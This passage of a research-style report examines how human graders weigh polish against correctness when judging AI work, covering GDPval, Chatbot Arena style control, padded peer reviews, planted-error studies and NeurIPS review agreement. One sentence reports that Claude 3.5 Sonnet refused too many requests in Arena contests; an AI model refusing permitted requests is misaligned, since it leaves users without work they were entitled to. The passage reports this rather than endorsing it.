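Better formatting may not account for all 5 points. Checking the deliverable against the instructions could have revealed a missing chart or schedule, which is a fault of substance. Patwardhan and colleagues also say the prompt encouraged rigorous checks for correctness, although the version they published is mostly about formatting. Besides changing the prompt, they let GPT-5 fetch material from the web and had it make four versions of each deliverable, from which a GPT-5 judge picked the best. The judge may have picked a version for its correct totals rather than its neatness. In the paper's text, Patwardhan and colleagues attribute the 5 points to prompting,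 but in the chart's caption they attribute them to prompting and the other changes together.

Removing the squares also removed a clue to authorship (Section 2), so GPT-5 could have gained even if nobody minded the squares themselves.

The effect of formatting could also be larger than 5 points. Nearly two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors, and the average includes deliverables that had no formatting faults to begin with. If formatting repairs caused the whole gain but affected only a third of deliverables, they raised those deliverables' chance of winning by an average of about 15 points.

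A cleaner experiment would take GPT-5's original PDFs, replace each black square with the intended character, and change nothing else. New graders could then compare either the repaired or the unrepaired file with the human deliverable. Any difference in win rate would come from the squares, but the experiment couldn't separate the effect of their appearance from the effect of graders recognizing the file as AI work.

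### Claude's appearance and GPT-5's accuracy

Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher win rate than GPT-5 (47.6% against 39.0%). Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude excelled in appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled in accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's higher win rate therefore suggests that graders gave a lot of weight to appearance. GPT-5 led on plain text, which has little layout, and Claude had the best results for every other type of file.

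But the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the file type may not explain the difference. The two systems also used different tools, since Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own app to use a new file-creation feature. Graders also penalized faults of substance, as Claude lost most often for failing to follow instructions.

The evidence for GPT-5's accuracy comes partly from the graders' written reasons, which can include only the errors they noticed. If graders were less likely to check the formulas in a polished spreadsheet, their reasons would overstate the accuracy of the model that made it. Claude's accuracy could therefore trail GPT-5's by more than the reasons suggest.

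### Holding content fixed, or adjusting for style

Researchers can test how much style matters by rewriting a deliverable without changing its content and seeing whether graders' verdicts change. Comparing two AI systems can't show this, because they differ in both style and substance. It is hard to make sure that a rewrite keeps the content the same, as with JudgmentBench's shortened memos.

To measure the effect of rewriting, judges also have to compare each rewritten text with the draft it came from. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds over-explained passages in AI-written answers to questions from sites such as Quora and Reddit. A model then rewrites these passages while keeping the answer's facts and point of view. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to real users' answers in 67.4% of comparisons. This doesn't measure the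 effect of the rewriting, because the users' answers also had different authors and content.

When rewriting is impractical, researchers can record the length and formatting of many ordinary answers and use regression to estimate how strongly each feature is associated with winning.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known use of regression for this purpose is style control, an adjustment that the research group running Chatbot Arena introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* in August 2024. It followed a surprising result earlier that year, when GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, came close to the top of the site's rankings. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests.

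The ordinary leaderboard used the Bradley-Terry model from Section 1, in which the logarithm of A's odds of beating B equals the difference in quality, w_A − w_B. Style control adds a term for each measured difference in style:

log odds that A beats B = w_A − w_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each starts as a relative difference:

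(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words). It gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that the γ coefficients are comparable.

The regression estimates the models' quality terms and the style coefficients together. Because each model has its own quality term, the style coefficients depend on how a model's results vary when its answers are longer or more heavily formatted than usual. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by their quality terms alone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the result as the preference people would have if every answer had the same style.

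Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time and that A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's, which is the unit of these coefficients. A's log odds of winning are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, a win rate of 54%, so the adjustment removes more than half of A's lead in log odds.

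GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place after the adjustment, and Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

These changes do not prove that the models that fell had been overrated. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. One answer to a tax question may be longer because it repeats itself, and another because it covers an exemption that the shorter answer missed. The regression measures the extra length but not the reason for it, so it makes the same deduction for both.

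Style control has since changed in several ways:

- **Default ranking.** *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025.
- **More features.** LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features.
- **An exception for search.** According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary model in August 2025, because style had different effects there.
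- **Other biases.** In May 2026, Arena added similar terms for votes taken partway through ordinary chats. They correct for a preference for the left-hand answer and for an advantage to models from the company that wrote the earlier replies.

Style coefficients also vary between groups of votes. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.169 in one stage of voting and 0.394 in another, and the coefficient for bold in the same two stages was 0.223 and −0.007. The margins of error are wide, but a coefficient estimated from one site's users is a poor basis for correcting the verdicts of a different group, such as engineers reviewing a test bench.

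In the largest recent test, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 user votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site similar to Chatbot Arena. Their estimates for single features depended heavily on what else the regression included. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold alone, 19% when they added other formatting, and 11% when they also added length and language. Variety of vocabulary had a stronger and steadier association, at about 17%, though it is debatable whether it counts as polish or as good writing.

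The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which lets readers see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

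GDPval could use the same approach. It has 13,860 comparisons across seven systems, and the three deliverables each system made for a task vary in length and layout. Researchers would need to replace markdown counts with features such as pages, charts and formatting faults. They would still face LMSYS's problem that an extra page may be padding or necessary analysis.

### Padded peer reviews

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, that tested whether useless length sways experts. The researchers padded ten reviews of submitted papers by hand. They repeated the summary in other parts of the form, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out answers that the reviewer had already given to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding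 any new assessment of the paper.

The 458 evaluators had served at the conference as reviewers or as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of several papers. Goldberg and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to rate either the original or the padded version of one review, without telling them that the experiment was about length. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. If we draw one rating of each version of the same review, the padded version has about a 64% chance of scoring higher, with ties split evenly. In GDPval's terms, this is equivalent to a half-credit score of 64% from padding alone.

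Evaluators also rated four specific qualities on a 5-point scale:

| Quality | Increase from padding |
|---|---|
| Coverage of all required aspects | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 |
| Support for its claims | 0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

The increase for coverage is the easiest to excuse, because a padded review had more text in every box of the form. But copying an abstract does not show that a reviewer understood the paper, and repeating a criticism does not support it, so evaluators apparently let a review's length affect how they judged its other qualities.

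Meta-reviewers, who have more responsibility, also preferred the padded versions, by 0.39 points compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers. There were only 124 meta-reviewers, too few to tell whether they were really less susceptible.

The effect could be smaller or larger in pairwise grading. Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators each saw only one version, and someone with both might notice that the longer one says nothing new. But two deliverables in GDPval rarely have the same content, so a grader can't identify padding just by comparing them. The padding also nearly tripled the length of the reviews, so a report that is 20% too long would probably gain less.

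### Experts comparing style and correctness

Few experiments ask experts to choose between a polished but wrong deliverable and a plain but correct one. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* came close by giving crowd workers, experts and judge models machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. That order is wrong for most professional work, where a client can overlook a grammatical mistake more easily than a false statement. But the answers were much shorter and simpler than a legal brief or a financial model.

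Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, measured agreement and preference separately. They asked disabled people to evaluate two sets of annotations identifying prejudice against disabled people in short stories. GPT-4o wrote one set, and the researchers compiled the other from annotations by other disabled people. Participants agreed with both sets equally but significantly preferred GPT-4o's, partly for its consistency and accessible style. A study that asked only for a preference might have concluded that GPT-4o was better at recognising prejudice.

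The participants were experts through experience rather than profession, and several people had contributed to the human annotations, which made consistency harder to achieve. The participants' preference may not have been a bias, because the annotations were meant to teach readers about inclusive language, and a clear explanation does that better than a confusing one.

Researchers can also remove differences in formatting before anyone grades. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on AI answers to questions about scientific literature. They told the AI models to write plain text and had another model make the formatting consistent, because bold text, bullet points and emojis are uncommon in scientific writing and might sway voters. The answers could still differ in length and tone, so they added style terms to their ranking model to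 account for this. Standardizing formatting suits written answers better than slide decks, where the layout is part of what the client ordered.

Researchers could make four versions of the same cash-flow forecast, each with a correct or faulty formula and a polished or plain layout. If accountants chose between the polished faulty version and the plain correct one, their choices would show how often polish outweighs the error. Pairs that differ only in formula or only in layout would show how much each matters separately. Some accountants would choose the faulty forecast because they missed the error. The next section discusses missed errors.

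### When a preference for polish is a bias

Patwardhan and colleagues treat graders' attention to structure, style, format and aesthetics as a strength of GDPval. This is reasonable for many deliverables. A client who orders a slide deck needs slides that an audience can read, and a chart that runs off the page is a defect. Completeness is also valuable, and it often takes extra length.

This defence does not apply to padding, which wastes the reader's time. Even polish that readers value can mislead a grader who treats it as evidence of accuracy. This can be a sensible shortcut with human work, because people who take care over layout often take care over the numbers. Suppose that half of all forecasts by human accountants are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate ones and 40% of the inaccurate ones are neat. A neat forecast then has a 67% chance of being accurate. But if an AI system formats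 all its forecasts neatly, neatness is no evidence of accuracy. If half of them are accurate, a grader who relies on experience with human work will overestimate a neat forecast's chance of being accurate by 17 percentage points.

Section 3 tests for missed errors by checking whether graders keep their verdict once they know what they overlooked. The same test works for polish. If a marketing director knows that two reports contain the same findings and still prefers the one with clearer charts, that preference is legitimate. An accountant who prefers a polished forecast but rejects it after learning that it has a faulty formula was relying on its appearance instead of checking it.

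How much polish should count also depends on whether someone will edit the deliverable before it is used. A professional who plans to edit GPT-5's report can remove stray black squares in minutes, but a wrong assumption on page 3 may mean redoing the analysis. The squares matter much more if the report goes straight to a client. Two of GDPval's graders could therefore disagree because one imagined the report going to an editor and the other to a client. Telling graders who will receive the work would prevent such disagreements.

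### Scoring substance and presentation separately

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* is a benchmark that asks separate questions about substance and presentation. AI agents complete 91 tasks across four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks, and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Every deliverable receives three assessments:

| Assessment | Method | Question |
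|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Pass or fail on each item | Did it follow instructions, use the right evidence and reach the right conclusions? |
| Analytical quality | Pairwise, against another AI model's work | Which is more thorough, rigorous and well supported? |
| Presentation | Pairwise, against another AI model's work | Which is more professionally presented? |

When graders judge presentation separately, a beautiful deck with a false conclusion can win on presentation and still fail the rubric items that cover the conclusion. Separate questions can produce very different answers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI and human imitations of 30 authors. For Tony Tulathimutte, readers preferred the AI version 18% of the time for style but 55% of the time for quality.

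But the answers to separate questions may not be independent. Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators also rated separate qualities, and padding raised the scores for all of them. In AA-Briefcase, the word "thorough" in the question about analytical quality may favour long deliverables, and an attractive layout may make an analysis seem more rigorous than it is. One safeguard would be to judge analytical quality from versions with the formatting removed, as SciArena does, and to use the original files only to judge presentation.

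Artificial Analysis then combines the three results into one Elo rating, so presentation can still outweigh substance. If the combined rating were a simple average, a system with 1,700 for the rubric, 1,700 for analysis and 1,400 for presentation would get 1,600. A rival with 1,550, 1,550 and 1,750 would get about 1,617 and rank higher, despite lower ratings on both measures of substance. The rubric results are the best starting point for readers who care mainly about correct conclusions.

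Another option is to stop good presentation from making up for a serious error. Artificial Analysis does something similar in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, its version of Harvey's legal work benchmark. Even a deliverable that satisfies every rubric item receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, such as a significant claim that the source documents do not support.

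## How many errors expert reviewers find in long reports, spreadsheets and slide decks

A rule that denies all credit for a serious error, like the one Artificial Analysis applies to legal work, works only if the grader notices the error. To measure how often reviewers notice errors, some researchers have planted a known number in a document, sent it to reviewers and counted how many they reported. Ordinary reviews can't be used to measure this because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

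### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

In a 1998 trial, Godlee et al. took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two. Blinding can stop a famous name from influencing a verdict, but reviewers whose copies had the authors' names removed found about as many weaknesses as the others.

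William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test the same year at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, using a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended accepting the paper.

A larger trial at the medical journal *BMJ* also tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers. Every reviewer assessed the first paper without training. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received a package for studying at home, and a third received nothing. On the first paper, as Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report, the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The later papers gave these averages:

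| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, 2–3 months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, their lead over untrained reviewers was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how reviewers did on the first.

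The reviewers were much better at deciding whether to reject a paper than at finding its errors. All three papers deserved rejection, and 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second one, although they had found less than a quarter of its major errors. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers have more chances to find a reason for rejection in a paper with nine major errors than in a consultant's report with one.

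The counts probably understate how many errors reviewers can find. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* test recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. Schroter and colleagues also suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. A pairwise grader may stop early for the same reason, which does no harm unless the other deliverable has a worse error.

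Haste doesn't explain the low error counts either. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of trials, untrained *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a manuscript. GDPval's experts spent almost exactly as long on a first grading, which involved reading two deliverables.

### Errors planted in spreadsheets

People find a larger share of errors in spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) covers nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found an average of 60% of the errors. But these participants only had to look for errors, often in small spreadsheets, while a pairwise grader also has to decide which deliverable is clearer, more complete and more useful.

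Reviewers with professional qualifications still miss many errors. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students searched six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The participants found only about 55% of the errors, although these were simple and conspicuous.

Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to correct a workbook with 42 planted errors (*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*).

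| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a company rule, such as overtime for an ineligible employee | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Most of the professionals considered the clerical errors irrelevant, so the 17% reflects what they thought was worth correcting more than what they were able to see. Software recorded every cell that participants selected, and those who looked at more cells corrected more errors. The number of cells they looked at accounted for about 64% of the variation in results.

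But reviewers sometimes looked at a cell and still missed the error in it. One formula gave a warning when spending exceeded 7,000, although a note on the sheet set the limit at 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals clicked on the cell exactly twice, and none corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine the number inside it. With only 13 professionals, the gap between the groups could be chance, but a senior accountant reviewing a junior's model could easily make the same mistake.

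Errors that researchers plant may differ from the ones people make by accident. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) therefore used 44 income forecasts that business students had built, which contained 97 accidental errors. Other students found 56% of these errors, close to the usual rate for planted ones.

These experiments used manuscripts and spreadsheets, not slide decks, so any detection rate for decks is an extrapolation. A deck usually gives results without the calculations behind them, but this may not make errors harder to find. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues asked 113 business students to find eight errors in a spreadsheet. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers, and overall they found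 about half of the errors. Omissions may be a bigger problem in decks, because a deck is supposed to leave things out. If a slide about debt doesn't mention a loan covenant, a grader cannot tell whether the author overlooked it or cut it for space.

### Why some errors are harder to see

When proofreading, people catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form a different word, such as "love" for "live", according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008). A wrong but plausible figure in a report is like the second kind of error. It doesn't look odd, so the reader has to recalculate it or compare it with the source to catch the error.

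Errors can be harder to see in a spreadsheet, because each cell displays a result and not the formula behind it. In an experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 experienced spreadsheet users searched for 15 planted errors and found 37% on average. They found 57% of the errors in which a formula performed its operations in the wrong order, but only 15% of those in which a number was stored as text. Such a number looks normal on the screen but may be left out of a total. The detection rate was 6% for a faulty lookup formula, which fetches a value from another table.

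Omissions are also hard to find, because reviewers usually work through what is on the page, and a missing item has no cell or sentence. Panko warns that people seldom detect omissions, especially when the author misunderstood the situation. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports detection rates approaching 90% only for typing mistakes and wrong cell references in short formulas, and far lower rates for faulty logic and omissions.

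But not every omission is hard to find. Anderson's participants noticed a variable missing from a formula 58% of the time, more often than any other error. They could inspect the rest of the formula and see that it was incomplete, whereas a reviewer has no partial formula to inspect when an accountant leaves a tax out of the workbook entirely.

Planning errors are also hard to see because the finished work is consistent with the mistaken plan. Aurigemma and Panko's students found 69% of errors in carrying out a correct plan, such as typing the wrong number, but only 48% of planning errors. Planning errors made up 84% of the total.

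A reviewer can quickly confirm that a cited source exists, but has to find and read the relevant passage to learn whether it supports the claim. Reviewers sometimes miss even citations to sources that don't exist. In 2025, Australia's employment department published a report for which it had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught these errors before publication. Deloitte then corrected the report, disclosed that it had used generative AI and agreed to refund part of the fee.

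Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise that a colleague had not written a book attributed to her. A reader without that knowledge would have had to look up each reference. We can't tell from this case how often such errors pass review, because errors that nobody noticed never became news. A report can also look sound while part of its evidence is missing. The department, for example, maintained that the recommendations were unaffected.

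### A tax memo with three errors

In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly advised that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gain. It did not mention that she would probably lose the exclusion if the sale were delayed past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. OpenAI's Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five.

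A grader could check every sentence of such a memo and find nothing false. To notice the problem, the grader has to ask what would happen if the sale were late, a question Anna did not ask.

Suppose a well-formatted version of the memo contains two further errors, invented for illustration. It gives Anna's gain as $236,000 instead of $263,000, which leaves out $13,000 of taxable gain. It also claims that an estate agent's commission doesn't reduce the gain, citing a real official guide that states the opposite. The competing memo is plainly formatted and has none of these errors.

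If a grader has a 30% chance of noticing each error, and noticing one doesn't affect the chance of noticing another, the chance of missing all three is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or 34%

A grader who misses all three errors still has to choose, and so judges by what is visible, such as the clear table comparing the two dates, the confident summary and the professional layout. If graders always prefer the attractive but worse memo when they notice no error, and always reject it when they notice at least one, it wins 34% of the time.

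Adding graders can help much less than one might expect. The next table compares a single grader with a panel of three whose members either take a majority vote or share what they found before choosing. It assumes that panel members recognise a genuine error once a colleague points it out.

| Errors in the attractive memo | It wins with one grader | It wins by a majority of three | It wins after three graders share findings |
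|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 34% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% | 12% |
| 3 | 34% | 27% | 4% |

A majority vote is worse than one grader at catching a single error that most graders miss. If 30% of accountants notice an error, usually at most one panel member will see it, and the others will outvote that person. GDPval's organisers could let graders read each other's written reasons before giving a second verdict. The graders should record their first verdicts beforehand, because reading each other's reasons would inflate any agreement measured afterwards.

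Experiments with teams support sharing, although the gains are smaller than the table implies. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students searched for eight errors alone and then in groups of three. The groups gained only by combining what their members had already found. Bishop and McDaid pooled the results of every possible group of three students in their experiment. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a similar comparison by Johnson and Tjahjono for computer code.

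| Experiment | Found by one person | Found by three | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code (Johnson and Tjahjono) | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Spreadsheet (Panko) | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Spreadsheet (Bishop and McDaid, simulated groups) | 58% | 81% | 93% |

All three groups fell short of the last column because people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

Graders also differ in how many errors they notice. If half of them noticed each error 60% of the time and the other half never checked anything, the average detection rate would still be 30%, but the chance that a randomly chosen grader misses all three errors would rise from 34% to 53%.

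In pairwise grading, unlike in the inspection experiments, the second deliverable can expose errors in the first. If one memo puts Anna's gain at $236,000 and the other at $263,000, the grader knows that at least one is wrong. If the plain memo mentions August 2027 and the attractive one doesn't, the grader can notice the omission. The comparison doesn't help when both deliverables contain the same error or leave out the same fact. Including human work doesn't prevent this. Panko cites intensive inspections of 85 real spreadsheets that found errors in 94% of them.

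### Checking work that comes from an AI system

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

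A blinded grader doesn't know which deliverable came from a machine, so simple deference to computers should matter less, at least where the blinding holds. But a complete, well-argued answer can still mislead graders who haven't yet worked out their own. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of AI-written solutions in which experts marked the errors, provides some evidence of this. For one part, clinicians assessed GPT-4's long answers to 319 medical exam questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was wrong on 80% of them. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

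One clinician answered all 319 questions. On the first 149, the clinician chose the model's answer 69% of the time and the official answer 46% of the time. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. On the remaining 170, this clinician's agreement with the model fell to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose to 58%. A second group of clinicians divided the same questions among themselves, and their agreement with the model stayed at about 54%.

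The warning may therefore have helped one doctor and had no effect on the rest. The researchers did not randomise the warning, and the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones. Some official answers may also have been wrong or reflected American practice, whereas most of the clinicians had trained in Britain. Even so, qualified people with half an hour and an internet connection often accepted a wrong answer that came with a full explanation.

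Another part of the collection allows a rough estimate of how many flaws expert readers miss. Two doctors checked each of 2,383 sentences in AI-written arguments about surgery. Both objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. Aurigemma and Panko point out that such overlaps between inspectors can reveal how many errors remain. If both doctors find a flaw with probability d, and they work independently, then

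flaws found by both / flaws found by only one = d² / 2d(1 − d)

With these counts, d is about 0.71, meaning each doctor found about 71% of the flawed sentences. There would be about 1,173 flawed sentences in total, of which both doctors missed 96. Unlike graders choosing between two reports, these doctors had instructions to examine every sentence. The true share each doctor found would be higher than 71% if some of the objections raised by only one doctor were mistaken, and lower if the doctors had the same blind spots.

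### Remedies

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, though the results varied widely between trials. Yet 81% of reviewers who attended the *BMJ* workshop expected to write better reviews. Panko finds the same overconfidence throughout research on spreadsheets. People remember the errors they caught but cannot count the ones they missed, so a grader's confidence is a poor guide to whether the deliverable is sound.

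The evidence for checklists is only slightly better. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a trial in which an additional review based on reporting guidelines may have slightly improved papers, but the result was inconclusive. A checklist could help most with omissions, because it prompts the grader to look for items that may be missing. A grader who reads "does the advice give the last date on which the client qualifies?" will look for August 2027. But, as with rubrics, whoever writes the checklist has to think of the deadline first.

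Thorough inspection takes far more time than graders usually get. Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial spreadsheet inspections use teams of three to five people, who each spend about 50 hours. Inspectors' detection rates fall as they tire, so software companies limit each session to about 100 lines of code. Inspecting every deliverable this way would be impractical for any benchmark. A quicker approach is to check a small random sample thoroughly. If 4 of a report's 40 citations don't support its claims, a grader who opens 10 chosen at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one.

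Graders need access to the sources to make such a check, but access alone helps little. Galletta and colleagues' students did no better when they could see the formulas, and the clinicians who could search online still accepted many wrong answers. Graders probably also need to be told to trace particular figures and citations, and to have a place to record the result.

It is unclear how well conventional software can replace human reviewers. In Aurigemma and Panko's study, two tools that flag suspicious cells usefully flagged genuine errors in five of 970 opportunities. But Powell, Baker and Lawson reported in 2008 that automated tools found most of the errors detected in their study of business spreadsheets. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the human inspectors in that study worked too quickly to find the planning errors that the tools had missed.

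Critiques written by AI models look more promising. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries of texts found about 50% more flaws if they saw a model's critique. If critiques had the same effect on the tax memo, a reviewer's chance of noticing each error would rise from 30% to 45%, and the chance of missing all three would fall from 34% to 17%.

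Recchia and colleagues caution that summaries are much simpler than work that requires deep expertise. A model that fails to account for Anna's deadline when writing a memo may also fail to account for it when criticising one. Critiques can also raise false objections, and a grader might reject the deliverable with the longer list of complaints without checking whether they are true. Recchia and colleagues note that most research of this kind tests whether people reach the right verdict and pays much less attention to whether they found the real flaw. For example, a grader could correctly reject the attractive memo because its font is too small, yet miss the flaw that would harm Anna.

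Pairs like the forecasts in Section 6 that differ only in a faulty formula would also show how often graders notice an error. If graders who notice the error always prefer the intact version, and the others choose at random, then

share who notice = 2 × share who prefer the intact version − 1

If graders who missed the error chose at random, a 65% preference for the intact version would mean that 30% of graders noticed it. Their written reasons would help check this, since graders who noticed the error could name it. Aurigemma and Panko warn that people tend to plant errors that are simple to define, so the test would be more realistic if some of the planted errors were omissions that professionals or AI systems had made, such as leaving out Anna's deadline.

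## Scientific peer review

Reviewers can miss most of the planted errors in a manuscript and still agree that a journal should reject it. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where Goldberg and colleagues tested padded reviews, has twice measured agreement on decisions to accept or reject papers, each time by sending a sample of submissions to two independent committees.

### Two committees judging the same papers

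Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two committees. On each committee, at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviewing, considered each of these papers. Authors replied to each committee's reviews separately. Area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but reviewers did not. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference.

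| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 39% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The random decisions in the third row assume committees that accept the same share of papers as the real ones but choose them by lottery. The real committees did better than that, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with new reviewers. The 2014 result is based on only 166 papers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 62%. The 2021 sample narrows the range to roughly 45% to 57%.

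The kappa values fall within the range of 0.29 to 0.41 estimated for GDPval in Section 2. But GDPval's figures measure agreement between individual graders, whereas each NeurIPS decision drew on several reviewers, an area chair and the authors' reply. A single reviewer would probably be less consistent than a committee.

Cortes and Lawrence also broke down the variation in about 6,000 review scores:

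| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Quality on which reviewers agree | 46% |
| A reviewer's opinion of a particular paper | 46% |
| A reviewer's general harshness or leniency | 9% |

After Cortes and Lawrence adjusted for reviewers' harshness, about half of the remaining variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers. They present this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they found between the two committees' average scores, but averages should agree more closely than single scores. By Section 1's formula for panels, the averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75.

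One possible explanation for the shortfall is that discussion made the scores of reviewers on the same committee more alike than independent scores would have been. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a reliability of only about 0.29 for a single reviewer.

### Why the committees agreed more on rejections

In 2014, when one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 82% of the time, while the figure for acceptances was 51%. Most of this difference comes from the conference's low acceptance rate. If two committees each rejected three quarters of papers at random, they would match about three quarters of each other's rejections but only a quarter of each other's acceptances. For both decisions, the real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

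The low acceptance rate also puts most accepted papers close to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve and a conference accepts the top 23%, the average accepted paper is about 0.6 standard deviations above the line, while the average rejected paper is 1.1 below it. A second committee is therefore less likely to reverse a typical rejection. Assuming that the committees' scores correlate at 0.55, the curve gives these results for different acceptance rates:

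| Share of papers accepted | Decisions that differ | Accepted papers that would change | Rejected papers that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
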